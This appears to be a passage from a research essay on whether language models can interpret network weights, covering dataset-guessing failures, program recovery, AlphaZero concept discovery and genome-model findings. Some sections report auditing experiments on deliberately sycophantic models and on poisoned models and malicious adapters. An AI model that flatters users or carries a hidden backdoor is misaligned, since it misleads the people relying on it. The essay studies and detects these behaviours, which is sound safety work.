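Labels don't help if they fit several possible answers. In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) tested three language models on small networks that classify recordings of brain activity. The models had to pick which of six tasks each network had learned, such as telling open eyes from closed or left fist movements from right. The best score was 0.33, hardly above the same model's 0.29 on control networks that had learned no task. Claude usually recognised the data set from the electrode layout and sampling rate, then chose the task for which that data set is best known. These networks had only 2,730 weights, so being small isn't enough to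 make a network readable. In *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, Alvi and Arróyave (2026) also had less success reading and editing trained models than having a language model write new ones.

### The pull of familiar answers

Ahmed tested how far such guesses can replace reading. He gave Claude the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 per network, without naming the classes or allowing any tools. For two networks, Claude correctly identified the training data as CIFAR-10, a very common set of small photographs in ten classes, with at least 90% confidence. But when Ahmed shuffled the values within each array of one network, which reduced its accuracy from 82% to 8%, Claude still answered "CIFAR-10".

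Claude's confidence fell to 45%, and it said its guess relied partly on CIFAR-10 being the most common data set of this kind. Under Ahmed's scoring rules, an answer given with less than 50% confidence counted as a pass. But Claude didn't notice the weights were scrambled, and it still claimed they pointed to colour photographs.

In a more revealing control, Ahmed moved CIFAR-10's four vehicle classes from their usual outputs, 0, 1, 8 and 9, to 2, 4, 5 and 7, and changed nothing else about the network. Claude correctly found that these four outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order, so it labeled the outputs for cars and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. If it had followed the computation from the pixels to the outputs, the new order shouldn't have mattered.

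Claude made similar errors with less familiar data. One network, trained on satellite images and 99.57% accurate, had an output for trees. Claude correctly identified a "dark green" feature that favoured this output, but labelled the class as frogs, one of the animals in CIFAR-10. It also named CIFAR-10 as the data set for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. Ahmed ran each of these tests once, so the exact answers may vary, but the errors were all in the direction of well-known data sets.

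Claude was much better at arithmetic than at naming data sets. It correctly worked out, without running them, that some networks had trained for only about three steps. It did this from the running variance, which by default starts at 1. Each training step keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of a new measurement, so after three steps 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains, and Claude recognised values close to this. It also ruled out colour images for two networks trained on black-and-white Japanese characters, although the prompt described the input as colour, but it then mistook the characters for digits, as in the better-known MNIST data set.

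Kundu's experiments on simple control tasks show that a network's shape can mislead a reader. He added unused inputs and outputs to every network so that their number wouldn't give the task away. The padded networks happened to have the same shape as those for a task called LunarLander, and Claude gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts. When he changed the shape, it matched a different task, and Claude named that one in 21 of 28 attempts. In this second version, Claude was right all seven times it mentioned that some inputs might be unused and wrong all 21 times it didn't, so the weights contained enough evidence to identify the task.

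Weaker models guess even more readily. In the tests by Goworek and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%. A correct answer about one well-known network is therefore poor evidence that a model has read the weights, unless its answer changes when the weights do.

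### Size and tools

A network can be read exactly if it is small enough. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) uses networks with 1,218 weights that play a repeated game with two possible moves. Each network carries out a simple program, such as copying the opponent's last move. A mid-sized open model from DeepSeek was given the weights and had to write down the program without using any tools. Its answer counted as correct only if the program it wrote made the same choices as the network after every possible sequence of up to ten moves by the opponent.

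The model succeeded in 62 of 66 replies. Familiarity can't explain this, because many of the programs were random and had no name. Whether the structure was visible in the weights didn't matter either. On the six programs used for this comparison, the model succeeded in 16 of 18 replies when the weights had a tidy structure, in all 18 when Crayton had disguised that structure, and in all 18 when the networks had learned the programs by ordinary training.

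In 34 of 36 replies on a related task, the model correctly listed the network's moves after 15 different histories. Crayton describes this as simulation, so the model was in effect running the network in its reasoning. It was much worse at repairing a network in which he had changed one output. It located the fault in five of 18 replies and fixed it in four, and it usually changed one weight when the fault involved two. Networks this small are also easier to run than to read. A simple search recovered all eight programs it was tried on from 256 observations of the network's behaviour.

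In Ahmed's tests, Claude worked through 125,000 weights by hand and reported that it had read the first and last layers closely but only sampled those between. Ahmed notes that perhaps no reader could follow so many numbers within one reply, so his results don't show what Claude could do with a calculator or code.

Kundu asked Claude to find the copying heads in Kundu's character-level language models, each of which had about 7.1 million weights in its middle layers. Claude could use Python to analyse these weights, but not to run any layer on an input. If a text contains "AB" and later another "A", a copying head attends to the earlier "B" and makes "B" more likely to come next. Claude found the main copying head in all 15 attempts by multiplying weight matrices and looking for the right pattern. It also named a few weaker heads that fell below Kundu's threshold.

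When asked for the training language, Claude said "English" all 15 times, so it was right only about the English model. Kundu had removed the matrices that link vectors to characters, so the remaining weights didn't show which character was which. The number of distinct characters was still a clue. Claude estimated about 75 to 100 for the Python model and 26 to 38 for the others, but it explained away the larger number and never considered Japanese. Astra had answered correctly in the original tests, but on different networks, so it isn't clear whether Astra is better at reading weights or had easier models to read.

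Tools let Claude find structure in a network far too large to read by hand, but they didn't show what the structure represented. Finding a copying head, for example, shows how a model processes text but not what it has learned from that text.

### A sycophant found through its vocabulary

In the sycophancy test, the reader had both tools and labels. Kundu trained three pairs of Gemma 3 270M models on short questions with a user's suggested answer. One model in each pair learned to give the correct answer, and the other learned to repeat the suggestion. Claude received both models' weights, the vocabulary, and the matrix linking the weights to the vocabulary. It identified the sycophantic model in all six attempts without running either model.

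Claude did this with much the same calculation as Dar and colleagues, multiplying each attention head's matrices by the vocabulary matrix and comparing how strongly the heads copied answer labels such as "A" or "3". The late heads copied these labels much more strongly in one model of each pair than in the other, and Claude reasoned that a sycophantic model has to read the user's suggestion and repeat it.

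Six out of six is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two attempts on each pair led to the same head and so were hardly independent. Someone guessing would get three pairs right one time in eight. The task also made the difference unusually easy to see, because about half the questions had a short label as the answer. Sycophancy in ordinary conversation needn't involve copying any particular token. When Kundu measured the attention of the heads Claude had named, they didn't meet his threshold for attending to the suggestion, though this test couldn't check whether they copied it. When Claude could see attention patterns, it named different heads, and those met the threshold.

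Kundu couldn't tell whether Astra had received the vocabulary in the original test. If it hadn't, the missing vocabulary might explain Astra's failure better than any difference between the two models. Testing both models with and without the vocabulary would settle this.

Goworek and colleagues tried a harder audit, in which Astra read weights as plain text and couldn't run code. It picked out a small language model in 10 of 10 attempts when they had poisoned the model during its original training, and in 7 of 10 when they had poisoned it afterwards. It picked out a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described what the poisoned model would do.

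## Whether people have learned anything new from a network's insides

Most of the facts that researchers have recovered from networks were ones they had planted or already knew, because other facts would have been hard to check. But if the reading view is right, people should sometimes be able to look inside a network and learn something about the world that nobody knew, and that they couldn't have learned more easily from the network's answers. The best attempts so far come from chess and biology, where the networks can't answer questions in words.

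### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising, and a tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts had counterparts in the network's activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people didn't have. Their study, first released as a preprint in 2023, can show that such a search is possible, but it provides no direct evidence about networks trained to predict the next token.

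They represented a concept as a vector v in the activations of one layer. In a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers recorded the activations z⁺ along the preferred line and z⁻ along a worse one, then looked for the vector that minimises

Σ |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strongly present in the preferred line as in the worse one. The researchers reversed it for concepts that AlphaZero avoids. Minimising the sum sets most entries of v to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the layer's numbers. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition as written, so any working version has to exclude it.

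Many vectors can satisfy the condition for a single comparison. Suppose the activations are (2, 1, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 3) in the worse one. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both satisfy the condition. If another rejected line has activations (1, 2, 0), only (1, 0, 0) of these two still does. Schut and colleagues therefore compared each preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves.

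To find unusual ideas, the researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the weaker. The researchers searched two late layers where positions from AlphaZero's own games varied along more independent directions than positions from grandmaster games (8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer).

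Most of the vectors they found were useless, so they applied two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it to copy the final version's moves on some of these positions, and tested it on the rest. They kept the concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which removed 97.6% of the candidates.

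The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of directions in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. But a concept that grandmasters already know can still pass the novelty filter if it rarely comes up in their games.

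### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts. They attempted four puzzles per concept unaided, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

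| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, so it probably isn't all luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

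In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose a natural developing move, bringing the bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with the h-pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. In the main continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because Black's pawn has moved and left the king exposed. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the grandmasters' comments suggest they were surprised by how AlphaZero combined such ideas. One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

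But after studying a dozen strange solutions, the grandmasters may simply have learned to look harder for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. As a control, they also trained the early version of AlphaZero on random positions, but they had no control for the grandmasters. A comparison group could study the same number of AlphaZero's solutions, from positions chosen without the concept vectors.

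The same control would help show whether anyone needed to examine the network's activations. The grandmasters were shown only AlphaZero's moves, which anyone with the program could get by entering the position. Players had already studied its games and picked out patterns by hand. The activations were used to choose positions that belong together, and the experiment doesn't show how much better this is than a good selection based on the moves alone.

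No one fully put the concepts into words, either. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop move as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but warn that this description may not capture it. They also linked it to known concepts, such as gaining space, by measuring how their vectors relate. If the grandmasters did learn the concept, they learned it from examples. People may have to learn the alien concepts that Olah expected in networks beyond human level in the same way.

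### Features in a genome model

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, is closer to a language model. It is trained on genomes instead of text, and it predicts the next token in a string of DNA. Researchers can ignore its predictions and keep its activations. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes doing this with the version that has 7 billion weights, which produces 4,096 numbers per token at each layer.

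*Interpreting Evo 2*, by the interpretability company Goodfire in collaboration with the Arc Institute, reports that sparse autoencoders trained on one of Evo 2's layers found features for a wide range of biological concepts. The Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* lets people browse features across 100 bacterial genomes, with the features ranked by how accurately they pick out known genomic concepts. This is good evidence that Evo 2 learned some biology from raw DNA, but ranking features by how well they match known concepts can't reveal unknown ones. Any features that represent new biology would be among those that match nothing in the databases, mixed in with features that mean nothing.

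Even the features that match known concepts may be less reliable than they look. One of them responded to prophages, viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it picked out the prophages cleanly, but in others it was noisy or responded to the wrong regions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79.

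The same study may have found some small new facts. Lindsey and colleagues scanned the genomes with classifiers built on a range of DNA models. They found 305 regions that at least two classifiers flagged as prophages but the published annotations didn't. The researchers reviewed the genes in every region and judged 22 to be likely viruses and 92 to be possible ones. One of the likely ones, in the bacterium *Gordonia iterans*, has eight genes for the virus's head and packaging, and ten for its tail.

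If laboratory work confirms these 22 regions, the classifiers will have helped people learn something that was missing from the annotations. But this would only weakly support the reading view, because the classifiers learned from labelled viral and bacterial DNA, and for some models the researchers also fine-tuned the weights. Conventional tools might also find the same regions, since the best of them did better than the classifiers on the known prophages.

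### The tree of life

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) examines whether Evo 2 represents how species are related. Goodfire took random stretches of DNA from more than 2,400 species of bacteria and averaged Evo 2's activations for each species. Random sampling kept two species from looking similar merely because their samples contained the same gene. Goodfire judged the results against a published evolutionary tree based on mutations in 120 genes.

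The species lay on a curved surface, and distances along it rose with evolutionary distance. Goodfire then trained a linear map to ten dimensions so that the similarity between two species would match their distance in the evolutionary tree. The correlation was 0.98 on the species used for training and about 0.9 on whole branches left out of training. Testing on left-out branches is stricter, much like testing a latitude probe on a country left out of its training data.

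Simple statistics explain much of this. The frequencies of each combination of up to four bases in a species' genome predicted the species' place in the ten dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9. Goodfire compares these frequencies to an author's style, which a language model can pick up from word use. The frequencies reflect evolution, so Evo 2 has learned something real about bacteria, but biologists could already measure them.

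The experiment took its labels from the published tree, so it could confirm what biologists believed but not easily add to it. A discovery might come from a species that Evo 2 places differently from the tree. The clearest mismatches involved Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria without cell walls, but Goodfire suspected that its own method of measuring distance handled them badly. A mismatch would count as a discovery only if later evidence, such as a tree built from other genes, supported Evo 2's placement over the published one.

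### A sign of Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire made a stronger claim about Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente. Pleiades has 7 billion weights and, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, learned from 1.9 trillion tokens of human genetic data. Its tokens stand for DNA bases and for methyl groups, chemical tags that affect which genes are active. Prima Mente trained it first to predict the next token and then on a reconstruction task.

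Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente ran fragments from 81 people, about half of them diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, through the model Pleiades and trained a separate classifier to predict the diagnosis from the activations. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers then tried to find out what the classifier relied on. Probes could read a fragment's methylation and length from the activations. Nine sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

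This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most. Fragment lengths already help detect cancer, but Goodfire says nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's. To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, kept the 11 most consistently useful of these 2,478 numbers, and fitted a simple classifier. They then tried the classifier on 25 people from another study, alongside classifiers that used signs of the disease identified in earlier research.

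| Information used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The hypothesis that fragment length is a biomarker for Alzheimer's is promising but not yet established. The companies ran the test themselves on only 25 people, so the intervals are wide and overlap a good deal, and the lower end for fragment length is close to chance. The combined classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51), so it may have found something specific to Alzheimer's. But fragment length could also depend on how a clinic collected or stored its blood samples, and Goodfire accepts that the finding may reflect this rather than the disease. Goodfire said validation in larger groups was under way.

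Only part of the Pleiades finding came from next-token training, too. Pre-training taught Pleiades to represent fragment length, but the link between length and Alzheimer's came from the labelled data on 81 people. A statistician could have found the same pattern using those diagnoses and the fragment lengths, which can be measured without the model. Inspecting the model helped by singling out length from the many things a researcher might have tried. Goodfire describes this as triage of hypotheses, which seems about right.

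### What asking yields

Asking a language model questions often reveals more of what it knows than inspecting its insides. Direct questions recovered most of the invented biographical facts that Karvonen and colleagues tested, for example, while their oracles recovered far fewer. Those facts weren't new to the researchers, but people can also ask a model for something new, and in mathematics they may be able to check the answer. If a model writes a proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. Even a checked proof may not prove the theorem people had in mind, because the formal statement can differ from it.

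A new proof from a model wouldn't show that its completions reveal everything it has stored, because the model may have worked out the proof while writing it, with no finished version in its weights. But someone who wants new mathematics cares little whether the proof was already stored, and can get it without examining the network's insides.

Olah's doubt that microscopes would be competitive therefore looks reasonable, at least for subjects that a model can write about. Schut and colleagues discarded nearly all their candidate concepts, then needed hours from some of the world's best players to show a modest gain. Goodfire's analysis led to one hypothesis about one disease. But asking a model has a special advantage in mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically. Medicine has no such checker, so a language model's suggestion about Alzheimer's would need the same tests on patients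 as one found inside Pleiades.

The doubt has less force for networks that don't use language, such as AlphaZero, which outputs moves, and Evo 2, which outputs DNA. People can still query a genome model with DNA. Genes with related functions often sit close together in bacterial genomes, so *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* proposes prompting Evo, a forerunner of Evo 2, with a gene's usual neighbours and using it to generate a new gene that might do a similar job. This could produce a useful gene, but it wouldn't explain why the gene works.

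Researchers can also change an input and see how the output changes. They could shorten the fragments given to Pleiades, leave the methylation unchanged, and check whether the predicted diagnosis shifted. This would reveal the importance of length without a probe or autoencoder, but researchers would have to suspect that length mattered before they ran the test. They can ask a language model to suggest properties to test, but for a DNA model, features in the activations may be one of the few ways to find them.

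Researchers could measure how much inspection adds by giving two teams the same biological model and the same budget. One team would see only inputs and outputs, while the other could also use the activations. Both would write down their hypotheses before anyone collected data from new patients. If more of the second team's hypotheses were confirmed, that team would have learned something from the activations that experiments on the inputs and outputs had missed.
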